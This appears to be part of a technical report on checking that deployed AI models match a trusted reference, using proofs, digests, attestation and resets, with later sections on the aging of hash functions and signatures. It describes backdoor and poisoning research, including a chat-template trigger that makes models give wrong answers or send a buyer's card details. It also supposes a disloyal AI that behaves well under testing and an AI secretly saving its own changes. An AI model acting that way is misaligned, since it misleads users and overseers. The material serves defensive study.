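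Proofs have become much faster to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion weights. By November 2026, *Sable* could prove *Qwen2.5-32B* in 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. That is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, though *Sable* ran on a more powerful GPU and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

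According to *Sable*, FlashProve has proved the computations of a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. FlashProve does provide zero knowledge, and took 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight per token. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately. Each proof is only about 3.6 kilobytes, but the tests used layers up to 768 values wide, compared with 4,096 in *Llama-2-7B*.

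Some published estimates greatly understate how practical these proofs are. Karvonen and colleagues treat zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to prove one token, so they estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. *Sable*'s figures imply that the 803 seconds covered about 2,048 tokens, so the whole answer would take around 13 minutes.

Even the newer systems need too much computing to prove every answer. A modern GPU can process 1,000 existing tokens through a 32-billion-weight model in well under a second, so proving that computation probably takes about 100 times as much computing as running it. A provider could instead prove a random sample of answers, or a few with serious consequences.

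Committing to the weights takes longer but is done only once for each model. *zkLLMPoT* needs 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so a trillion would take about a day and a half. The verifier also has to know that the commitment came from the reference copy. If the provider computed it alone, the proofs show only that the same unknown weights produced every answer. An auditor with access to the reference weights should recompute the commitment. The proof must also cover the complete input, including any system prompt the provider added.

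### Choosing a method

| Method | What the verifier assumes | Cost | Help needed from the provider | Smallest change it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System fingerprint | The provider reports it honestly | Almost none | Must return the field | Any change the provider reports, with no sign of its cause |
| Statistical test | The provider treats test prompts like any others | Under $1 per test in 2024 | None | Sometimes 8-bit weights; often misses a substitute used for a fifth of requests |
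| Token-DiFR | The verifier's own copy and machine are correct | One fast run over each sampled answer | Seed and method of choosing tokens | 4-bit weights in about 300 tokens; 8-bit working memory in 1,000 to 5,000 |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The same | One fast run, plus a few bytes per token | Must record internal values | 4-bit weights in a few tokens |
| Random path | A substitute's trace differs in many places | 5.8 ms to commit and a 3.4 MB proof for a 7-billion-weight model | Must commit to each trace | A differently trained version; usually misses one altered activation |
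| Two servers | At least one is honest, and both round alike | Two full runs | Both must commit to their traces | Any change that alters the answer |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography is sound and the commitment is correct | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-weight model | Must produce the proofs | Any change that alters the proven output |

For an open-weight model, recomputing a random sample of answers is probably the best check for most users, because it takes little compute and detects most of the changes providers make to save money. Unless the provider of a closed model agrees to help, users can only run statistical tests comparing its answers with earlier ones or with those from another provider's service, and either set may not have come from the reference copy.

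## What identical weights do not show

A matching digest is neither necessary nor sufficient for two copies of an AI to share the behaviour and goals that people usually care about. It is not necessary because two different files can define exactly the same function.

### Two files with the same function

A very small neural network can illustrate this. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and produces one output, y:

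h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + 5h₂

A file that lists the weights in order contains 1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 5. If both inputs are 1, then h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and y is 2 × 3 + 5 × 2, or 16.

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, changes the file's contents to 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 2, so it has a different digest. For the same inputs, y is 5 × 2 + 2 × 3, which is still 16. The two networks give the same output for every input because they add the same two products in the opposite order.

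The number of possible orders for the hidden units in a layer of 4,096 has more than 13,000 digits. Each order gives the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences when the computer adds numbers in a different sequence. In the small network, doubling the weights leading into a hidden unit and halving the weight leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged. A thief could use such changes to disguise stolen weights, since a search for the original digest would find nothing.

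Two weight files can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to further training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same output on every input but that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change. The conversion adds a layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change to that weight, so it leaves them all as they are.

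Suppose a developer later tries to train a dangerous habit out of both networks. The original may improve while the converted one does not change. Their digests would have differed from the start, even though no comparison of their earlier answers could have distinguished them. This is a good reason to reject a copy with the wrong digest even if it passes every behavioural test, unless someone can explain the difference.

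### A changed prompt

A digest of the weights covers only the weights, so two copies with the same digest can still differ in what they can do. For example, a copy with access to a payment tool can spend money, and a copy without it can't. An adapter can change the calculation itself. The original program multiplies by a weight matrix W, but a program with an adapter multiplies by W + BA. The small matrices B and A come from a separate file, so the digest of the file that holds W doesn't change.

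The system prompt is the easiest part to change. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok had been bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said whoever made the change had got around its review process for prompts.

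Hashing Grok's weights would not have revealed the cause of this behaviour, which xAI traced to the prompt. Attesting the whole serving configuration, including the prompt, could have let users' software detect a mismatch before Grok answered, provided users had a digest of the approved version. But someone who could bypass the review might also have been able to approve a new reference digest.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review every change. This helps outsiders judge the official prompt, but it doesn't show them that the running chatbot uses it. For that, the service would also have to attest the prompt's digest.

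Two months later, xAI removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic content. If xAI had approved that directive, an attested prompt would have matched the company's reference, so users would have had to read the prompt to find the problem.

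### A few extra lines in a chat template

An attacker can also put the same kind of instruction in a chat template, where it is less visible. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 open-weight models. The new lines checked the user's message for a trigger phrase, such as "please answer precisely", and if it was present, inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original.

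With the altered template, average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent when the trigger was present. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had actually wanted him to become a priest. The template had almost no effect on answers to questions without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it.

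The attack can do more harm when a model acts for its user. Fogel and colleagues altered a template to react to the words "Card Number" and "CVV", then gave the model an online shopping task. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the model sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally.

A digest can detect a changed chat template only if it covers the template. Fogel and colleagues used GGUF, a format that packs the template and quantized weights into one file, so a digest of the whole file would differ from the clean version's even though a digest of the tensors alone would match. Other releases store the template separately with the tokenizer, which is where *BadTemplate* (2026) inserts its malicious instruction. Every weight file would then match its published digest, and detecting the change would require a manifest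 of the complete release.

Third parties usually make GGUF files, so most people who download one have no trusted digest to compare it with. Attestation alone wouldn't solve this, because a machine running a file altered to include a malicious template would accurately report that template's digest.

Fogel and colleagues provide a program that compares a downloaded template with the developer's official one, but they consider this impractical on a large scale because many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons. Reviewing each distinct template only once could reduce the work, since by their count the over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could then publish a list of approved digests, though they would need to watch for disguised triggers. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when Fogel and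 colleagues uploaded altered files.

### Faults in approved software

Attestation is least useful when the provider introduces a fault by accident. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude models received worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the serving system, none of which involved retraining a model.

From 5 August, one fault misrouted about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic balanced its traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same type of server, so some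 users had much more trouble than others.

On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai and Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third fault began with numerical precision. Claude calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then compute different results for which token was most likely, and the program sometimes dropped that token altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong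 results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran nearby or whether debugging tools were on.

A digest of the weights would not have detected the misconfiguration or the compiler bug. It might have detected the misrouting, but only if the servers for longer inputs held different weights, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

Attesting the whole serving configuration would have shown users that something changed in late August. But Anthropic made the changes itself and would presumably have published new reference values to match. The compiler bug had been there all along, so a reproducible build would have reproduced it. A public history of measurements would have let users compare the dates of changes with those of their complaints. That might have helped a little, but Anthropic had its own records and still struggled to connect the complaints with particular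 changes.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on its live systems. That is the right remedy, because only tests of the answers can show that approved software works badly. Attested safety filters have the same limit. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that proving a filter ran doesn't prove that an answer is safe.

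### A poisoned reference

A system with the right weights and configuration can still be dangerous if the reference copy was flawed from the start. An attacker might be able to introduce such a flaw by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption researchers had often made, that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

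The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

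The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

Souly and colleagues measured the attacks' success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated, and successful attacks caused increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

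The researchers also trained a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could give a leading model a hidden political agenda. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish because it is easy to measure, and their largest model was far smaller than today's best systems. Developers also train their models further after this stage, and in the language-switching experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, the study undermines the reassuring argument that poisoning becomes impractical as training sets grow.

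None of the tools for checking copies would detect such a backdoor, because the signature, the digests and even an exact replay of the training would all match.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some cases no practical examination of the reference copy, even by experts before it is distributed, would reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

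Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme and works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker outputs whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

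Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it has essentially no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is unproven, and it covers only testers who can send inputs and read outputs. An expert who studied the weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't work out how to trigger the backdoor.

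The second construction hides the backdoor even from an expert with the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple kinds of network. In the main version, a network with one hidden layer sorts an input x into one of two classes:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. An attacker chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the classification.

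The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random numbers unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are very hard and base some encryption methods on them. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can find the key by subtraction.

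This proof doesn't cover large language models, whose training adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. But the result shows that failing to find a backdoor can be weak evidence that none exists, even if experts examined all the weights and did everything possible.

Replaying the training wouldn't necessarily help either, because the attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Deriving every random number from a short seed by a fixed rule, as Gensyn did when training Open-1B, would probably also leave an attacker too little freedom.

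An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If a training procedure can learn the rule from those labels, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported the argument.

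This is encouraging for someone investigating a known backdoor, but it helps little in finding an unsuspected one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. It also doesn't apply if the attacker tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

Preserving a flawed reference model more carefully makes the flaw last longer. If the flaw is a backdoor, for example, error correction repairs damage to it along with damage to everything else. Once somebody discovers the flaw, people can use the model's digest to identify every exact copy and withdraw it, as a manufacturer uses serial numbers to recall a faulty part.

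### Goals that change through learning

Even if the reference is sound and the configuration is right, the AI may still change as it works, because it has to learn about the world to act well in it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction doesn't protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". They explain how such changes could affect an AI's goals. If an AI stored its goals in a separate file, its operators could hash that file and let the rest of the system learn. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI's values might be too. New experience could then alter the goals along with everything else. Even a separate file might not be enough, because it would describe the goals using concepts that the AI keeps revising. For example, an instruction to protect democracy could stay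 the same while the AI's idea of democracy changed.

If an AI updates its weights to learn a new language, their digest changes as completely as it would if the AI had abandoned its purpose. An AI that instead learns by keeping notes can leave its weights fixed, and the digest will still match however much the notes change its behavior.

Finnveden and colleagues propose ways for an institution to limit this drift even if individual AIs are prone to it. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to states it had already tested. For work that requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced ones and block dangerous actions. The institution could also keep testing its AIs in simulated situations, including crises in which a disloyal system would have a chance to do harm.

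For difficult decisions, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask for its judgment. Because the copy would first have to be briefed on the present, the institution could start several copies and give each the evidence in a different order. If their conclusions depended on the order, that would suggest the briefing, rather than the original values, was determining them.

### What a digest adds to a reset

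Resets and comparisons with the original are only useful if the institution can be sure that the restored AI is the one it tested. To establish this, the testers record a digest of the complete state they examined, including the weights, any adapter, the prompt and any stored memories. At each reset, the software hashes the state it is about to load and does not start the AI if the digest differs. With attestation, a remote supervisor can check the same thing, within the limits of the hardware and assuming that nobody alters the memory after loading.

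Checking the digest protects against a tamperer who replaces the tested state with another, and against an experienced AI that secretly saves its own changes as the new starting point. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that a reset works, so the digest fills a gap in their plan.

The digest doesn't show whether the tests were good enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI can easily recognise some inputs that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until somebody showed it those factors. The signature-based backdoor works the same way, and a human attacker could plant it, so the problem is more than a theoretical worry about a scheming AI.

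One proposal is to supervise an AI closely whenever it meets such an input, and to use tools that reveal what is happening inside it. Supervision seems safer, because the hidden backdoor in the one-hidden-layer network suggests that looking inside a model may not always work, though nobody has proved this for more complex systems. Resets undo harmful drift, but they can also make this problem worse by restoring any flaw in the original, including a backdoor that further training might have weakened.

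People or AIs also have to judge whether a change is drift or sensible learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a less informed copy a faithful summary of what the experienced AI wants to do. If the copy is confident that the plan breaks a rule it never wanted broken, something may have gone wrong. But they warn that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the copy should object only in clear cases. A digest can prove which copy gave the opinion, but not whether the summary was fair.

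### The cost of staying the same

An institution could freeze an AI's weights, erase its memory after each task and start again from the tested state. Drift would then have little time to build up, and testers could concentrate on short tasks. This would probably work well for routine jobs that require little background knowledge.

A frozen AI doesn't learn from its work. Finnveden and colleagues concede that constantly resetting every system "isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". A researcher who forgot each day's results would make little progress, and an adviser with centuries-old knowledge would need a long briefing before every decision. A longer briefing is more likely to change the AI's judgment, which the reset was meant to prevent.

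One proposed compromise for skilled work is for an institution to look for the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it a new skill, then test the result thoroughly. The new version would become the next reference, with its own digest, and a signed record could link it to the previous version. Later generations could check that nobody had skipped a step or inserted an untested version.

That record couldn't show how far the goals had moved in total. A hundred small changes, each acceptable on its own, could add up to something the founders would have rejected. The institution would therefore need to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, which is another reason to keep the oldest reference and its digest.

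Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution that feared drift above everything else could forbid its AIs to consider troubling arguments, stop philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress so that unfamiliar questions never tested its original values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That seems plausible for an institution willing to stop learning, but much less certain for one that wants its AIs to keep discovering things. Finnveden and colleagues also hope few institutions would choose to stop inquiry, and they note that resetting AIs could raise serious ethical problems if the AIs' own welfare matters.

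## How hash functions, signatures and hardware keys age

An institution that compares each new AI with its oldest reference copy may one day depend on a digest that is centuries old. MD5, the oldest hash function still in common use, dates from 1992, so nobody has seen whether a hash function stays secure for even half a century, but the record so far does show which properties fail early. Signatures and hardware keys will probably fail well before the digests they authenticate.

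### How MD5 and SHA-1 fell

Ronald Rivest published MD5, which produces 128-bit digests, in 1992. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its compression function, using a starting state that a real MD5 computation wouldn't have. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found two different messages with the same MD5 digest. The IETF did not rule out MD5 for digital signatures until 2011.

NIST specified SHA-1, which produces 160-bit digests, in 1995. Finding a collision by birthday search would take about 2⁸⁰ hash computations. In 2005 Wang's group announced an attack that needed at most 2⁶⁹, according to *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024). NIST responded the next year by encouraging a rapid move to the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. Nobody produced a SHA-1 collision until 2017.

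| | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 | 2002 |
| First theoretical collision attack | 1996 (4 years), on the compression function | 2005 (10 years) | None on the full function |
| First practical collision | 2004 (12 years) | 2017 (22 years) | None on the full function |
| Official withdrawal | 2011 (19 years), for signatures | End of 2030 (35 years), for all US federal uses | None planned |
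| Preimage attack on the full function | Slightly faster than trial and error | None | None |

Standards bodies withdraw hash functions late because so many products have them built in. NIST (2022) gave companies eight years' notice that the federal government would stop buying cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. Someone who waits for official withdrawal may therefore rely on a hash function for years after attackers have learned to produce collisions.

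### What an old digest still proves

Attackers exploited collisions in both of MD5's best-known failures. In 2008 researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest and got a commercial authority to sign the harmless one. The signature was also valid for the other certificate, which let them issue certificates for any website. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, forged a Microsoft signature in a similar way. In both cases the attacker had helped write the file that somebody else signed.

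To replace an honestly made file without changing its MD5 digest, an attacker needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. Nobody has publicly found one for full MD5. A preimage attack from 2009 takes about 2¹²³ operations instead of 2¹²⁸, and *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an improved version. A billion machines that each tried a billion files a second would still need more than 300 billion years to try 2¹²³ files. An MD5 digest from 1995 is therefore still good evidence that a small file is unaltered, provided its maker prepared it honestly.

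A collision attacker also has to prepare both files before anyone records the digest, so a method discovered in 2050 won't help them replace a file whose digest people recorded in 2026. This holds even if the file came from a dishonest developer, as long as the developer couldn't make collisions at the time. However, governments may be ahead of published research. Flame's makers used a collision method that academic cryptographers had not seen before.

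NIST's policy on SHA-1 reflects this difference. In 2015 NIST told federal agencies to stop using it to generate signatures and timestamps, but still let them use it to verify old signatures.

The reassurance about MD5 is weaker for very large files. For two terabytes of weights, Kelsey and Schneier's shortcut for long files reduces MD5's strength by about 35 bits, to 93. In 2025 Bitcoin miners together made about 10²¹ guesses a second. At that rate, machines could try 2⁹³ MD5 inputs in about four months, although comparing each result with 2³⁵ stored states would slow them down. The project would be enormous, but a large state could plausibly attempt it. SHA-256 has about 221 bits of strength for the same file.

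### How far the attacks on SHA-256 reach

Researchers found practical collisions for SHA-256 weakened to 27 of its 64 rounds in 2011 and to 28 in 2013, according to *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025). *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (2025) reported one for 31 rounds, which took 1.2 hours to compute on 64 processor threads. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 35 rounds.

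Theoretical attacks, which nobody has the computing power to carry out, go a little further. They stayed at 31 rounds for more than a decade, until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them to 37. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) describes an attack on 38 rounds that takes 2¹⁰⁴ operations instead of 2¹²⁸. The 39 steps in its title refer to SHA-512, and its method gives no useful attack on 39 rounds of SHA-256. It does reduce the attack on 36 rounds to 2⁵⁸ operations, which a well-funded group could carry out.

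Guo and colleagues have a preimage attack on 47 rounds, but preimage attacks have an easier standard to beat, because trial and error takes 2²⁵⁶ operations. The previous record, for 45 rounds, saved less than a third of that work. Preimages that people can actually compute reach only 20 rounds, in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026).

The best collision attack still leaves 26 of SHA-256's rounds unbroken, which is a large margin. But the pace of these attacks is a poor basis for predicting when SHA-256 will fail, because the theoretical record didn't move for over ten years and then rose by seven rounds within months. Users of MD5 and SHA-1 had eight and twelve years' warning, respectively, between the first serious attack and the first practical collision. SHA-256 users may get similar warning, but nothing guarantees it.

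### Brute force and the laws of physics

In a brute-force attack, someone tries inputs until one works, so the cost depends on the length of the digest and the price of computing. Cryptanalysts look for a shortcut in the function's design. The 2017 SHA-1 collision took about 2⁶³ computations, and brute force would have taken more than 100,000 times as many.

Bitcoin mining uses SHA-256, so it is a convenient measure of brute-force capacity. At the 2025 rate, miners made about 2⁹⁵ guesses a year and would need around ten billion years to find a collision. If the world's capacity doubled every two years, then in about 67 years they could find one with a single year's work. Computing may well not grow that fast for that long, but an institution planning for centuries shouldn't count on SHA-256's 128 bits of collision strength when SHA-512 offers 256.

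Physics sets a limit on such growth. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. The radiation that fills space has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, and cooling a computer below that would use at least as much energy as it saved. At 2.7 kelvin, one irreversible bit operation uses about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

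At this minimum, 2¹²⁸ operations need about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 2.4 terawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much in 102 days, so the bound alone doesn't rule out a collision search. 2²⁵⁶ operations need about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, roughly one 17-millionth of that amount.

The calculation counts one bit operation per attempt, but a single SHA-256 compression takes roughly 100,000, so even an ideal machine would need about eight years of the world's present electricity output to make 2¹²⁸ attempts. Real chips are far less efficient: a good Bitcoin miner uses about 15 trillionths of a joule per guess, and at that rate the search would use more than 20 million years of the world's electricity.

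The bound applies only to erasing information, so a *reversible* computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that could run a search like this. More importantly, the energy calculation for 2²⁵⁶ operations would be irrelevant if a mathematician found a way to produce second preimages for SHA-256 in 2⁶⁰.

### What quantum computers would speed up

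A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Each value has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability that measuring the qubits gives that value.

Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm can search for a preimage. It starts by giving each of *N* candidates an amplitude of 1/√N. If only one candidate is right, each step raises its amplitude by roughly 2/√N at first, and a measurement after about 0.8 × √N steps almost certainly finds it. For a 256-bit digest, that means about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

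The search is still impractical because its steps are slow and have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, which is very optimistic for a function as complicated as SHA-256, it would take about 10²⁵ years. Splitting it among a billion quantum computers would make it only about 32,000 times faster, because the speedup grows with the square root of the number of computers.

Experts disagree about whether quantum computers would help find collisions. In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp described a method that takes about 2⁸⁵ steps for a 256-bit digest but needs a quantum memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries. Daniel Bernstein objected in 2009 that this much hardware would be more useful as ordinary processors, since 2⁸⁵ of them sharing the usual search could finish in about 2⁴³ steps each. A 2017 method by André Chailloux and colleagues needs far less memory but takes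 about 2¹⁰² steps. Whether it beats a classical search depends on how many more resources a quantum step needs than a classical one, and for now the difference is enormous. Bernstein's objection seems right for any hardware now foreseeable.

### Shor's algorithm and signatures

Quantum computers threaten signatures much more than hash functions. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently by finding how often a sequence repeats.

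Factoring 15 illustrates the method. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders repeat in a cycle of four, 7, 4, 13 and 1. Raising 7 to half the length of the cycle gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. An ordinary computer can't find the length of the cycle for a number with hundreds of digits in any reasonable time, but a quantum computer could. A variant of the algorithm recovers private keys from elliptic-curve signatures.

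Most current attestation uses RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. AMD's chips sign their reports with elliptic curves, and AMD's root certificate uses RSA. Intel has moved its server chips to elliptic-curve attestation.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need have fallen quickly. The main difficulty is that qubits make errors, so the computer needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced this to under one million. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) and several later papers reduced it further by assuming different hardware.

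| Date | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, connected in a flat grid |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, each qubit linked to ten others |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting, connected in a flat grid |
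| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days | Neutral atoms |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour | Cat qubits |

On roughly comparable hardware, the RSA estimates have fallen by a factor of about 20. The drop from the first estimate to the last is nearly 900-fold, but this exaggerates the progress because the two assume different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the source of the larger March estimate, cautions that the Pinnacle design needs connections that are harder to build and error-correcting codes that researchers have not simulated thoroughly. The October figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026). Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the estimate assumes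 that this kind never happens.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts today's most advanced quantum processors at a few hundred physical qubits at most, although experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms that could serve as qubits. The work comes from Oratomic, a company that benefits if neutral atoms look promising. None of these estimates shows when anyone will build a large enough machine, but it would be reckless to wait for one before replacing signatures.

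An attacker with a quantum computer could forge attestations without opening a server or stealing a chip, because manufacturers publish their root certificates, including the public keys. Someone who worked out AMD's private root key could create certificates for chips that don't exist and sign any measurement. The root key is longer than 2,048 bits, so the calculation would take longer than the table's estimate, but the attacker would have to do it only once.

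This kind of attack does undermine trust in older signatures. Someone who recovers a private key in 2045 can sign a false manifest and date it 2026, and the signature alone won't distinguish it from a genuine one. A transparency log would remain partly useful because its Merkle tree depends only on a hash function, but attackers could forge the operator's and witnesses' signatures on its checkpoints.

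### Replacing the signatures

In August 2024 NIST published standards for two signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA's security depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, while SLH-DSA's depends only on the strength of a hash function. Someone who already relies on SHA-256 to identify a model therefore has to trust little else to use SLH-DSA. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The extra size hardly matters when a developer signs a model only once, and SLH-DSA looks like the better choice for a reference copy meant to last.

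A NIST draft from November 2024 would discourage the use of 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The US National Security Agency wants the software and firmware of national security systems to be signed with new algorithms by 2030.

Attestation is harder to convert to post-quantum signatures than ordinary software. ML-DSA signatures are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long, but AMD's report format reserves only 512 bytes for the signature, so AMD will need a new format. A chip also contains a permanent program that checks the signature on the first firmware it loads. If that program accepts only RSA or elliptic curve signatures, an update can't fully fix the problem, because an attacker with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept. Servers bought today may therefore become permanently unreliable for attestation once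 large quantum computers exist.

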